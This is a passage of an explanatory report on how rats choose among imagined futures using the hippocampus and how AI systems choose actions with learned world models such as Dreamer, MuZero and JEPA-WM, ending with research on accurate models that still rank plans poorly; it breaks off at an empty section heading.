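*Goals and Habits in the Brain* reports that damage to the hippocampus abolishes hesitation, but that claim is too strong. *A Machine Learning Approach for Detecting Vicarious Trial and Error Behaviors* notes that experiments disagree about whether rats with a damaged hippocampus hesitate less when they only have to tell two visual patterns apart. It also cautions that hesitation may be related to deliberation without being the same thing.

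### Sweeps down the arms

Each place cell in the hippocampus is tied to its own spot, so researchers can record many of them at once and work out a rat's location from which cells are firing. The location they decode is sometimes different from where the rat actually is.

Adam Johnson and David Redish reported in 2007 that this happened at choice points. One of their two mazes had four T-shaped forks in a row, with food on only one side in each session, so the rats had to learn the route again. Johnson reports results from 21 new sessions with six rats, whose errors fell quickly over the first laps. In the other, two rats learned over 15 sessions to turn left or right at a single fork depending on a tone. When a rat paused at the important fork, cells for places ahead of it began to fire in order. The position the researchers decoded moved from the fork along one arm towards a feeder, then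 along the other.

These forward sweeps were the first good sign of something like rolling a model forward. Like hesitation, they were more common early in learning and became rarer once the rats could predict the results of a simple choice. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes the sweeps as correlated with the animal's eventual choice, but Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, cite the 2007 experiment as an example of how difficult it had been to predict behaviour from such activity.

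Later recordings showed that the alternation can be very regular. In *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019) found that as rats ran towards a fork, their place cells switched between representing the two paths ahead about eight times a second. Nautilus' *In Brain Waves, Scientists See Neurons Juggle Possible Futures* explains that the cells alternated in time with the theta rhythm, a regular wave of activity in the hippocampus, though not always perfectly. The alternation became stronger near the fork but, according to Neuroscience News' *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths*, did not appear to control directly which path the rat took.

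A result from 2025 makes it harder to treat this alternation as a comparison of options. Abraham Vollan, Richard Gardner, May-Britt Moser and Edvard Moser recorded from place cells and grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations and lie in a neighbouring region. They found that sweeps pointed alternately to the rat's left and right, even when it was running freely with no fork ahead. Some sweeps extended into places the rat had never visited and could not reach. The pattern continued during dreaming sleep. Vollan and colleagues interpret it as a way to sample the surrounding space. At a fork, such a scan would fall on one arm and then the other even if the rat was not deciding between them. The rat might still use the scan to plan, but the alternation alone is not evidence that it does.

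The choice itself may be easier to find outside the hippocampus. *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* describes recordings from both regions while rats ran along a shared stem before turning left or right. Slow patterns of activity in each region predicted the coming turn well above chance while the rat was still on the stem. On the faster timescale of the theta rhythm, sequences in the hippocampus represented the alternative paths, while those in the prefrontal cortex predicted the path the rat would take. This roughly fits the idea that the hippocampus generates possible routes and the prefrontal cortex helps select one. But a signal that predicts a turn may only reflect a decision already made elsewhere in the brain.

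### Replay and the route to a goal

Place cells also fire in sequence when a rat is asleep or sitting still. Patai and Spiers (2021) define this activity, called replay, as a compressed sequence of place cells that follows a path through a familiar environment, forwards or in reverse. Replay usually occurs with a short burst of fast electrical waves called a sharp-wave ripple.

Pfeiffer and Foster tested whether these sequences point to where the rat is about to go. Four rats searched for liquid chocolate in an open square arena, two metres on each side, with 36 small wells in the floor. Each day a different well was "home". The rat had to find chocolate at a random well, return home for more, and then repeat the cycle. For the first 19 rounds each day, the random well was a new one, so each of those trips home was between two points that the rat had not previously connected.

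The researchers recorded up to 250 cells at a time in each rat and found 2,028 sequences that met their criteria, lasting about a tenth of a second on average. When the rat was away from home, the sequences ended at the home well more often than at any other well. They also matched the path the rat was about to take much better than the one it had just taken, even during the first 19 rounds. When the rat was about to go elsewhere, the sequences followed that path instead, and home appeared in them less.

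This is better evidence that rats use a map than the short-cut experiment of 1946 provided, because these rats remembered a place and took new routes to it. In *Neuronal signature of spatial decision-making during navigation by freely moving rats*, activity in the last ten seconds before a rat left a start box similarly represented paths to the wells where it might find food. But neither experiment shows how the rat picked its destination. A sequence that runs to the home well may be part of deciding to go there, or it may come after the decision and help the rat find the way. Pfeiffer and Foster suggested that the sequences might link places along the route to values or actions, which the rat could use as it ran. They noted that nobody knew whether the sequences could find the best path round a barrier.

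In 2021, Anna Gillespie and colleagues concluded instead that replay helps to store memories, not to plan the next choice. Four rats chose among eight arms of a maze, only one of which held a reward, and the rewarded arm changed from time to time. Before each choice, the rat had to hold still at a port in the centre, which gave replay a good opportunity to occur. The replay favoured arms that had held rewards earlier and arms the rat had not visited for a while, and its content was unrelated to the arm the rat chose next.

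The two experiments differ in ways that could explain this. Pfeiffer and Foster's rats had a fixed goal all day and had to find a route to it from somewhere new, while Gillespie's rats already knew the routes and had to work out which arm was rewarded. If replay is a kind of Dyna, it need not be about the next choice, because the agent also benefits from updating values it will use later. Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw made this idea more exact in a 2018 model, where the usefulness of replaying a memory is how much it would improve future choices in the remembered state, multiplied by a measure of how soon and how often the animal expects to be in that state again. Their simulations produced forward sequences before a run and backward ones after a reward. But a theory in which replay may concern the next choice, a later one or an old reward is hard to refute unless someone calculates the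 usefulness of each memory before looking at the recordings.

A simpler process may also explain part of the pattern in these sequences. In 2025 Caitlin Mallory, John Widloski and David Foster reported that for about three seconds after a rat stopped, replay avoided the path it had just taken. They reproduced this with a model in which cells that have recently fired are harder to activate again. Sequences that avoid the past path will tend to match the future path better than the past one, even if the rat is not planning. This can't fully explain the sequences that ended at the home well, but it makes the contrast between past and future weaker evidence of planning.

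Interfering with replay affects behaviour. In an experiment published in 2012 that Pfeiffer and Foster cite, researchers used electrical stimulation to interrupt ripples in awake rats. The rats got worse at the part of a task that depended on remembering where they had just been, but not at the part with a constant rule. The interruptions could have stopped them from planning the next turn or from remembering the last one properly.

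### Switching off parts of the brain

Kevin Miller, Matthew Botvinick and Carlos Brody designed a task in which planning and simple reward learning lead to different choices. In their 2017 experiment, a rat first poked its nose into one of two choice ports. One choice port made the left reward port available 80 per cent of the time and the right one 20 per cent of the time. The other choice port did the reverse. One reward port delivered water on 80 per cent of visits and the other on 20 per cent, and these probabilities swapped without warning.

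Suppose a rat chooses A, which doesn't usually lead to the right-hand port, but this time it does, and the rat finds water there. A model-free learner will choose A again because A was followed by water. A rat with a map of the task should switch to B, because B usually leads to that port. The 21 rats behaved mostly like planners. In six of them, the researchers used a drug to temporarily silence the hippocampus or the orbitofrontal cortex. Silencing either region made the rats' choices depend less on planning, but didn't simply make them random.

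This is causal evidence, which recordings of sweeps and replay can't provide, and the task doesn't require a rat to find its way through a maze. But it doesn't show which step the drug disturbed, because the drug was active for the whole session and the rat needs its map both to choose a port and, afterwards, to learn correctly from an unusual result. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan had also warned in 2015 that a clever habit can look like planning in tasks of this kind. If the good port is always either the left or the right one, an animal can learn to recognise which situation it is in and have a separate habit for each.

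In 2022, Miller, Botvinick and Brody separated the orbitofrontal cortex's role in learning from its role in choice. In their task, a rat chooses between A and B, so the values of A and B matter for choosing, while the value of the reward port matters for learning from what happened there. Cells in the orbitofrontal cortex reflected the value of the reward port more strongly than the values of the two choices. The researchers then briefly silenced the region with light. Silencing it as the rat found out whether it would get water changed the rat's later choices, but they found little effect when they silenced it only while the rat was choosing.

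The orbitofrontal cortex had looked like a good candidate for where a planner evaluates imagined outcomes, since its cells reflect what an expected outcome is currently worth. Miller and colleagues' result suggests that, in this task at least, those values are mainly used to train some other part of the brain. A rat can represent what it will get and how good that is without using either representation to choose.

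### The step that picks one

The recordings show candidate futures fairly clearly, but not the comparison that picks one of them and starts the rat moving. Some experiments, mostly with simpler tasks, have found activity that looks like such a comparison. When a monkey watches moving dots and reports their direction with its eyes, some cells in a region at the side of the brain fire faster and faster as evidence for one direction builds up, and the monkey moves its eyes when the firing reaches a certain rate. Johnson and colleagues apply this scheme to the simpler choice of whether a rat should go on exploring an object or leave it. But when Leor Katz and colleagues silenced that brain region in monkeys in 2016, the monkeys' decisions about the dots hardly changed.

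*Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes a brain-scanning experiment in people in which activity in the caudate, one part of the striatum, reflected values they had worked out by looking ahead, while activity in the putamen, another part, reflected values they had learned by long practice. When people chose between a planned option and a practised one, activity in a region at the front of the brain reflected the value of the option they chose. That activity could just as well be a result of the choice as its cause.

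The brain may not compute a choice in any single place. In 2025 the International Brain Laboratory, a group of laboratories that run the same experiment, published recordings from more than 600,000 cells in 139 mice. The mice turned a small wheel left or right depending on where a striped pattern appeared, and signals related to the choice were spread across much of the brain. If regions settle on an action by influencing one another, no single region has to make the choice, which would help answer the regress question. It would also make the mechanism hard to isolate, because most of the cells that reflect a choice would contribute to it without causing it on their own.

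The most direct evidence that activity in the map can produce an action comes from mice in a virtual corridor. Nick Robinson and colleagues reported in 2020 that when they used light to activate place cells for the spot where the mice usually got a reward, the mice started to lick as if they were there. But licking is what a mouse does at a reward, and the experiment did not give the mice two possible futures to compare.

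Modellers of the hippocampus have to fill this gap to make their simulated rats move. *Coincidence Detection of Place and Temporal Context in a Network Model* describes an imaginary rat that runs a maze using simulated place cells. The modellers used a rule in place of the other brain regions that take part in selecting an action. The rat moves to any neighbouring position whose cell is firing, but it may not go backwards. For the rule to work, they also had to set up the connections so that the right cell would fire at each point. The rule gets the rat round the maze, filling the same gap in the model that Tolman's extra principle filled in his theory.

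## How AI systems choose with a learned world model, 2018 to 2026

A world model is the part of an AI system that predicts what will happen, usually given a proposed action. Some world models can now simulate a video game as fast as a person can play it. But a world model is not a policy or a controller by itself, as Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026) point out in *From World Models to World Action Models*. An engineer has to connect it to something that plans or decides, just as modellers of the hippocampus have to add a rule to make a simulated rat move.

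### A prediction for each proposed action

Zhang and colleagues write a world model that looks one step ahead as

y ~ p(y | o, a)

Here o is the current observation, such as a camera image, a is an action, and y is the next observation or state. The model takes o and a as inputs and draws y from a range of more and less likely results. If we gave such a model the view from the T-junction, it would return a picture of food for the action "left" and a picture of water for "right", but it has no output that means "go left".

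According to the survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning researchers often use "world model" to mean a transition model combined with a function that predicts rewards. For a hungry rat, such a model would return "food, worth 10" for the left turn and "water, worth 1" for the right. This is closer to a choice, but something still has to propose the two turns, compare the numbers and move the rat's legs.

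World models differ in what they predict. Some predict the next video frame. Others predict a latent state, a list of numbers that a neural network uses to summarise an image, so they don't have to reproduce every shadow and texture. Others predict how a few points on the objects in view will move, or calculate positions and speeds as a physics simulator does. A few predict which simple statements about the scene will be true. These use preconditions and effects much as STRIPS did, but a neural network derives the facts from the camera image.

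The action can be a motor command, a camera movement or an instruction in words. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) also includes passive models, which predict from past observations alone and so can't show how the results of turning left and turning right would differ.

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a model on recordings of Minecraft, a game about mining and building with blocks, and let a person play inside it. The person completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall, because the model predicted the result of each key press and mouse movement well enough. The person had to choose every action, since the model only predicted results. If the person had let go of the controls, the model would have kept predicting the results of doing nothing.

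### A controller with 867 parameters

The computer scientists David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber gave the modern field its name with *World Models* (2018), which revived a design that Schmidhuber had proposed in 1990. Their system has three modules:

- **Vision** compresses each video frame into a short list of numbers.
- **Memory** predicts the next list from the current one, the action, and a running summary of what has happened so far.
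- **The controller** turns the current list and the running summary into an action.

For a car-racing game, Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 runs by a driver that acted at random, and trained the vision and memory modules on them. The vision module has 4,348,547 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the memory has 422,368. The controller has 867, less than 0.02 per cent of the total. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get the steering, accelerator and brake settings. They searched for good weights with an evolutionary method, which tries many slightly different controllers and shifts the weights towards those that score best.

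This fully answers the regress question, since a controller with 867 weights is hardly large enough to understand a racetrack. The controller reads the memory's running summary, which contains information about what is likely to come next, without comparing possible futures. That information is useful even without planning. When Ha and Schmidhuber gave the controller only the vision module's output, the car drove unsteadily.

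They used the model more ambitiously in a version of the game Doom where the player has to dodge fireballs. There, the memory module also predicted whether the game would end (*Dropout's Dream Land*, 2021). Because the score was how long the player stayed alive, this prediction was enough to train a controller entirely inside the model and then transfer it to the real game. The controller had 1,088 parameters, according to *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the work.

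The system got its goal from the game's score, which affected the controller only during training. The trained controller produces one action for each situation, so nothing has to choose between alternatives.

### Practice in imagination

Danijar Hafner's Dreamer agents, which began to appear soon afterwards, replaced this design. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that they merge the vision and memory modules into a single model trained as a whole. Their controller, a policy network, is much larger and learns from imagined experience. Sutton's Dyna had learned from imagined steps in the same way, but in small mazes.

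*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes Dreamer 3, the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human recordings. In one experiment, the researchers prevented either the rewards or the reconstruction of observations from shaping the model's internal representations, and found that Dreamer depended mostly on the reconstruction. This resembles latent learning in that Dreamer, like Blodgett's rats, benefits from learning about its surroundings whether or not they contain a reward.

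Dreamer 4, which Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2025, never plays the real game during training. It learns in three phases:

1. The world model learns from 2,541 hours of recorded play to predict what follows each action.
2. The researchers add a policy, which learns to copy the recorded players, and a reward predictor, which learns to recognise when a player has completed one of 20 tasks, such as making a certain tool.
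3. The policy practises. Starting from a recorded moment, it takes an action, the model predicts the result, the policy acts again, and so on. The reward predictor scores the imagined run, and a value network estimates the reward still to come when the run stops.

Suppose the value network scores a situation at 0.4. If an imagined run from there earns 0.7, training makes the actions in that run more likely, and if it earns 0.2, training makes them less likely. Dreamer 4 uses only whether the run earned more or less than the score, not by how much, which stops tasks with large rewards from dominating the rest.

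When Dreamer 4 plays the real game, its policy turns the situation and the current task directly into key presses. It has already compared good and bad futures by then, as in Dyna. This makes it fast, but it can switch only between goals it has practised. If it were in the place of one of Spence and Lippitt's hungry rats, it would first have to practise going to the food, though it could do so in imagination, without another run in the maze.

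Hafner and colleagues also designed the network so that the current task affects the policy but has no direct effect on the predictions. Otherwise the model might have learned from the recordings that players who set out to get a diamond tend to get one, and predicted success whatever the policy did. The predictions correspond to belief and the task to desire, so the design fits the Humean view that belief is not supposed to depend on desire.

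In 1,000 test games of an hour each, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90 per cent of the time and an iron pickaxe 29 per cent of the time. It found a diamond in only 0.7 per cent of the games, although experienced players need only about 20 minutes to get one. An agent that imitated the recorded players, starting from Google's vision-language model Gemma 3, made an iron pickaxe in 11 per cent of games, so practice in imagination helped. The researchers wrote the sequence of tasks that Dreamer 4 followed, so it learned how to make a pickaxe but didn't work out for itself that it needed one.

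Dreamer 4 is still the latest version Hafner lists. He now runs a robotics company, Embo (2026), which announced in November that its robots' "brain" will practise motor skills in imagined scenarios. Other researchers are still building on Dreamer 3. An agent in *Latent Imagination for Parameterized Action Spaces* (2026) has to choose a type of action and then its details, such as a direction. In training, it imagines one step for each type from the same situation and compares the steps' values. When it acts, it runs its network once, without imagining or comparing steps.

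### MuZero's tree of moves

DeepMind's MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), does compare futures at the moment of choice. Earlier programs for Go and chess searched through possible moves using the rules of the game, whereas MuZero had to learn a model. For each imagined position, its network outputs a value, an estimate of how well the game will turn out, and a policy, which gives a probability to each possible move. For each imagined move, it outputs the reward and a new internal state. MuZero then chooses a move like this:

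1. From the current position, it follows a path of imagined moves. It favours moves that have led to high values so far, and moves that the policy considers promising but the search has seldom tried.
2. When the path reaches a position the search hasn't visited, the network estimates its value.
3. The search uses this estimate to update the average value of every move on the path.
4. After a fixed number of paths (800 for a move in Go), MuZero normally plays the first move it has tried most often.

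If 600 of the 800 paths began with one move and 200 with another, the program plays the first. It needs nothing beyond this count to choose a move. Like the Bellman equation, the search carries values back from later positions to earlier ones, but it explores only the promising part of the tree. The policy suggests moves for the search to evaluate, just as Dickinson and Balleine thought a stimulus-response connection suggests acts for a rat to evaluate. The search also trains the policy to predict which moves the search will try most often.

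MuZero matched the superhuman play of its predecessor AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, and set a new record on 57 Atari video games. The model that serves as its map learns to predict only rewards, values and the policy, and its internal states don't have to resemble the board. It therefore contains little knowledge irrelevant to winning, which narrows the gap between knowledge and action but allows little latent learning. For example, a MuZero agent that wandered through an empty maze for ten days would have no rewards or values to learn from.

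More recent systems keep the learned values and change the search. TD-MPC2, a program for controlling robots, also learns rewards and values without learning to reproduce images, and it plans its movements as it goes (Rajkumar, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026, *K-PWM*). WebDreamer, an agent that operates websites, uses language models for every step. In the version that *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) tested, a single language model proposed three actions, described what would happen after each in three separate simulations, and rated every simulation ten times. A rating was 1 for success, 0.5 for being on the right track and 0 otherwise. The agent took the action with the highest average rating, but this gave little benefit to agents that already had a tutorial to follow.

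WebDreamer comes close to putting a small thinker inside the agent, since a language model rates the simulations and rating them requires understanding them. The regress still ends, because the last step only compares average ratings. But explaining how the agent chooses now also requires explaining how the language model produces a rating.

### Searching for a way to match a picture

MuZero has to learn what is valuable in each game. DINO-WM (2024), V-JEPA 2-AC (2025) and JEPA-WM (2025) avoid this because an operator gives them an image of the desired result, such as a block in a certain position. Each system has an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a predictor, which estimates how an action will change that list. The system then searches for actions that it predicts will bring the list as close as possible to the goal image's list.

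These systems usually search with the cross-entropy method, which Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, describe:

1. **Sample.** Draw a number of action sequences at random around a central plan.
2. **Score.** Use the model to predict where each sequence leads, and measure the distance from there to the goal.
3. **Keep the best.** Discard all but the few sequences with the smallest distances.
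4. **Refit.** Make the average of those sequences the new central plan, and make their spread the new spread for sampling.
5. **Repeat** steps 1 to 4 for a set number of rounds.
6. **Act and replan.** Carry out the first part of the central plan, take a new picture and begin again.

For example, a toy cart is at 0 on a track, and the goal image shows it at 10. A plan is two moves, each negative if backwards, and the model predicts the cart will end at their sum. The search starts with a central plan of no movement and a spread of 4 for each move. It tries four plans per round and keeps two.

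| Round | First move, second move | Predicted position | Distance to goal | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 1 | 7 | 3 | yes |
| 1 | 2, 6 | 8 | 2 | yes |
| 1 | −3, 1 | −2 | 12 | no |
| 1 | 4, −5 | −1 | 11 | no |
| 2 | 5, 5 | 10 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | 6, 3 | 9 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 2, 4 | 6 | 4 | no |
| 2 | 3, 1 | 4 | 6 | no |

The two plans kept from round 1 average 4 for the first move and 3.5 for the second, so round 2 samples around those numbers, with spreads of 2 and 2.5. After round 2, the best plans average 5.5 for the first move and 4 for the second, which should bring the cart to 9.5. One sampled plan would have reached exactly 10, but the method uses the average of the best plans, without scoring that average. The cart now makes its first move. If a wheel slips and the cart stops at 5 instead of 5.5, the next search starts from 5 and can correct the error.

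Unlike Dickinson and Balleine's model, random sampling doesn't need a stimulus to suggest an act, so it can produce any act, including one the system has never performed. But it is a poor way to find long plans. In a maze with fourteen forks, almost no random route makes every turn correctly, so the search has to use the distances to identify which wrong plans are nearly right.

For each decision, the released version of JEPA-WM samples 300 imagined plans in each of 30 rounds, or 9,000 in total. Zhang and Li found that, with this search and regular replanning, it steered a ball to its goal in a simulated maze in 91 per cent of trials and pushed a T-shaped block into place in 68 per cent. DINO-WM, an earlier design with the same image encoder, succeeded in 85 and 69 per cent of trials, respectively. Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC has picked up and placed objects with a real robot arm.

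*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) compared five encoders and found that a newer one, V-JEPA 2.1, was the most consistent. With V-JEPA 2.1 used to plan its movements towards distant goals, a simulated robot arm succeeded in 23 per cent of trials when it followed a plan without looking again, and in 30 per cent when it replanned as it went. Imagining all the way to the goal raised success to 47 per cent. Replacing the distant goal with a series of nearby ones produced the largest improvement, to 76 per cent, but these nearby goals came from an expert's demonstration, so someone else had chosen what the system should aim for next, as with Dreamer 4's list of tasks.

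Alrasheed and colleagues also used the world model to choose among eight actions proposed by a trained robot policy. This raised the policy's success rate from 65 to 77 per cent. Good proposals can therefore make up for some of the weakness of random search.

A goal image is easy to replace, so these systems, like STRIPS, can switch goals without retraining. Like it, they also cannot weigh one goal against another.

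### LeCun's cost module and configurator

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a fuller design in 2022. In his paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, the world model estimates what the agent can't observe and predicts the results of imagined actions. Several other modules turn those predictions into behaviour.

The cost module supplies the motivation. The designer fixes one part of it, the intrinsic cost, which works somewhat like pain or hunger. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model and the cost module estimate its cost. The actor adjusts the sequence to minimize the predicted cost, then carries out the first action. LeCun also allowed for a quicker mode in which the actor responds directly to the situation, and suggested that the agent could train this mode to imitate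 the slower one, as practice turns a deliberate act into a habit.

This addresses the role of motivation, which Tolman left unexplained when he wrote "given the proper motivation". Hunger raises the cost of every future that doesn't include food, and the actor chooses actions that reduce the cost. Because all the costs add up to one total, the agent can also weigh food against water.

The configurator raises the regress question again. This module sets up all the others for the task at hand and provides subgoals toward a distant goal. Doing that well seems to require understanding the task and deciding what matters, which is most of what the whole agent was meant to do. LeCun left open how the configurator could learn to break a task into subgoals.

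Researchers have mainly built the predictive part of LeCun's design. He wanted the model to predict an encoder's numerical output instead of pixels, which he called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. V-JEPA 2 and its successor learn from video this way, and LeWorldModel (2026) learns its encoder and predictor together. The cross-entropy search serves as the actor. In V-JEPA 2-AC and JEPA-WM, the distance to one picture replaces the cost module, and a person does the configurator's work by supplying that picture.

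| Design | Source of the goal | What proposes actions | What scores them | How it picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and Schmidhuber | the game's score | the controller | the score, in training only | one output per situation |
| Dreamer 4 | a task set by researchers | the policy | learned reward and value, in training only | a draw from the policy's probabilities |
| MuZero | the game's result or score | search guided by a policy | learned rewards and values | the move tried most often |
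| DINO-WM, JEPA-WM, V-JEPA 2-AC | an image | random sampling | distance to the image | the average of the best plans |
| LeCun's proposal | built-in costs, and subgoals from the configurator | the actor | the cost module | the lowest predicted cost |

### Models that predict their own actions

In 2026 many robotics researchers turned to world action models, which generate an action and its predicted result together. *EVO-WAM* (2026) gives the general formula, which in simplified notation is

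(V, A) ~ p(V, A | h, ℓ)

V is a short video of what will happen, A is the series of actions that should make it happen, h is the current readings from the robot's cameras and joints, and ℓ is an instruction such as "fold the towel". An ordinary world model takes the actions as input, but this one outputs them and takes the instruction as input instead. *Entangle* (2026) describes versions that also accept a recorded demonstration of what the robot should do.

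Zhang and colleagues distinguish four ways to build one:

- **Imagine, then execute.** One network generates a video of the task going well, and another works out which movements would produce that video.
- **Use the video network's features.** The second network reads the first one's internal numbers before it has produced a finished video, which is faster.
- **Generate both together.** A single network produces the video and the actions.
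- **Predict only in training.** The network learns to predict video alongside actions, but the robot runs only the part that produces actions.

Some networks can be used in several of these ways. *HWAM* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 can predict the result of a given action, infer which action led from one image to another, or act as a policy that generates both the video and the action. It produces behaviour only when someone selects the policy setting.

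World action models already perform well. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) describes one that took second place in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in simulated household tasks. In *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026), Yuan, Yuan and colleagues tested another, Cosmos Policy, on 24 simulated kitchen tasks. It succeeded in 65.9 per cent of its attempts overall, with 94 per cent on the easy tasks and 31 per cent on the hard ones.

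At first sight, world action models have no gap between knowledge and action. Their designers include the response in the prediction, much as Tolman and his colleagues included it in their definition of "expects" in 1946. But the robot's motors carry out the predicted response, so the link between knowledge and action is a mechanism as well as a definition. The model's output resembles the hen's call in Millikan's example, which both describes a situation and directs an act.

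A world action model produces useful acts because it has learned from recordings of people and robots doing useful things. Someone who wanted a towel folded guided the robot's arm through the task, and the network learned which movements tend to follow that instruction. Most of the choosing took place before or during the recording. Dreamer 4 keeps the task from influencing its predictions so that it won't predict success regardless of the action. A world action model does use the task, because its video is supposed to show success. The video is therefore closer to a picture of what the robot is meant to do than to a neutral forecast, and it doesn't show what would happen if the robot did something else.

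A separate way to choose is needed again when the model generates several possible actions. Each run starts from random noise, so the same scene and instruction can lead to different actions. Yuan and colleagues repeatedly restored a simulated kitchen to the same state and tried up to 16 of the model's proposals. Picking one at random succeeded 68.9 per cent of the time. Always picking the best would have raised this to 79.2 per cent, but that requires knowing the results in advance. A robot that takes the first proposal is picking at random, so it needs a way to score the proposals to do better. Cosmos Policy can also predict a return for each proposal, which is a value in the sense that MuZero uses. With that addition, the design again has a proposer, a model and a scorer.

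A robot may not need to generate predicted video when it acts. A model called Fast-WAM learns to predict video during training but generates only actions afterwards. Its developers found that removing the video from training hurt performance more than omitting it when the model acted. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (2026) points out that omitting the video avoids most of the computation, since generating it takes far more than generating the actions. The paper also cautions that the evidence came from conditions like those in training, where a well-practised response is most likely to be enough. If Fast-WAM does equally well in unfamiliar conditions, a robot can get most of the benefit of a world model without consulting one when it acts. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller similarly drove better with a memory module, though it never used the module to look ahead.

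## Accurate prediction and poor choice in AI systems

A world model can get much better at predicting without helping the planner that uses it choose better actions. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this problem and named it objective mismatch. Engineers usually train the model to match recorded results, on the assumption that better predictions lead to better choices, but the planner uses the model to find the action that will earn the most reward.

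### How a more accurate model picks the worse act

Suppose a robot has to push a block to a mark on a table and can push it gently or hard. Two world models predict how far from the mark each push will leave the block.

| | Real distance | Model A predicts | Model B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle push | 2 cm | 6 cm | 3 cm |
| Hard push | 3 cm | 7 cm | 2 cm |

Model A's errors make both pushes look 4 cm worse than they are, so a planner that uses it still chooses the gentle push, which is better. Model B's errors are only 1 cm, but they make the gentle push look worse than it is and the hard push look better, so the planner chooses the hard push.

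A model's average prediction error also covers many situations that the planner will never encounter, or where every action works equally well. The model can therefore have a low average error and still be wrong in the few situations where the choice of action matters.

Lambert and colleagues looked for this effect in two standard simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged robot called the half-cheetah run. They trained 1,000 models for the cart and 2,400 for the half-cheetah, and compared each model's accuracy with the reward a planner earned by using it. The planner tended to earn more with more accurate models when accuracy was measured on recordings of expert performance, but accuracy and reward had no clear relation when the data covered the whole range of possible situations. With some of the cart models, the planner's reward peaked during training and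 then fell, although the models' predictions were still slowly improving.

The researchers also deliberately altered a good model to make it worse for planning. With the original model, a planner earned a reward of 176 on the cart task, where experts earn more than 179. The researchers then adjusted the model's last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the model's accuracy. The reward fell to 98, while accuracy on test data rose slightly. This shows that an accurate model can lead to poor choices, though ordinary training does not select for such models.

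One remedy they tried was to give more weight in training to situations near the path an expert would take. This helped when there was little data, but it requires knowing a good path in advance. In 2023, Wei, Lambert and colleagues sorted the proposed remedies into categories in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, but they still described how best to learn the model as an unresolved question.

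### Trying out the plans that the planner passed over

A planner carries out only one plan, so nobody normally finds out how the others would have ended. In a simulator, an experimenter can go back to the same moment and try every plan. Zhang and Li did this with JEPA-WM and DINO-WM, which score each plan by the distance between its predicted result and a picture of the goal.

They ran the released models unchanged on four simulated tasks, with 144 episodes of each. In PointMaze the system steers a ball through a U-shaped maze, in Wall it goes from one room to another through a door, in Push-T it pushes a T-shaped block into place, and in MetaWorld it moves a robot's gripper to a point beyond a wall. For each episode they took the 64 plans from the last round of a small search, carried out each one from the same starting state, and measured how far from the goal it ended. They divided this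 distance by the largest distance that counts as success, so a plan succeeds if the result is below 1.

To measure how well a model chooses, they calculated a normalised regret:

normalised regret = (cost of the top-scored plan − lowest cost) / (average cost − lowest cost)

Regret is the sum of the numerators over all episodes divided by the sum of the denominators. A model that always picks the best plan gets 0, and picking at random gives 1 on average. Suppose four plans have real costs of 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.6, which average 1.8. If the model scores the second plan best, its regret is (1.2 − 0.6) / (1.8 − 0.6) = 0.5. That is halfway between perfect and random, but the robot fails even though the planner could have chosen a plan that succeeds.

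JEPA-WM's normalised regret was 0.38 on Wall, 0.58 on Push-T and 0.61 on PointMaze, so choosing plans by its scores was much better than choosing at random. On MetaWorld it was 0.94, too close to 1 to distinguish from random choice. On PointMaze, at least one of the 64 plans succeeded in 130 of the 144 episodes, but the top-scored plan succeeded in only 81. In the other 49, a plan that failed scored higher than any that reached the goal.

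The scores worked better on the random plans from the first round of the search, where the normalised regret on PointMaze was 0.39. This makes sense because each round discards the plans with poor scores. The plans that reach the last round all have good scores, and the scores are least accurate at measuring the differences that remain between them.

Zhang and Li then compared this small search, which tries 320 plans in 5 rounds, with the released system's search of 9,000. These are the success rates for JEPA-WM on PointMaze:

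| | Small search | Wide search |
|---|---|---|
| At least one finalist succeeds | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| The top-scored finalist succeeds | 56.2% | 75.7% |
| A random finalist succeeds | 34.0% | 76.9% |
| The planner follows one plan to the end | 61.8% | 77.1% |
| The planner replans as it goes | 89.6% | 91.0% |

After the wide search, the top-scored finalist did no better than one drawn at random. The same was true, to within about three percentage points, for both models on PointMaze, Push-T and Wall. Even in episodes where a few finalists succeeded and others failed, the top-scored one had hardly any advantage.

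The score still matters in a wide search because it determines which plans survive the earlier rounds. A random finalist succeeds three times in four only because of that selection. But the last step, where the planner is supposed to pick the best finalist, adds almost nothing to the success rate.

The usual tests of these systems don't reveal poor choices, because a planner that gets a new observation after each move can correct a bad choice before it ruins the episode. With replanning, JEPA-WM succeeds on PointMaze about 90 per cent of the time with either search method, even though it misses more than a third of the available successes with one and its final choice is no better than chance with the other. Zhang and Li recommend that researchers also report how often a single plan succeeds and how well the model ranks plans whose real results are known.

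### Wrong predictions and wrong values

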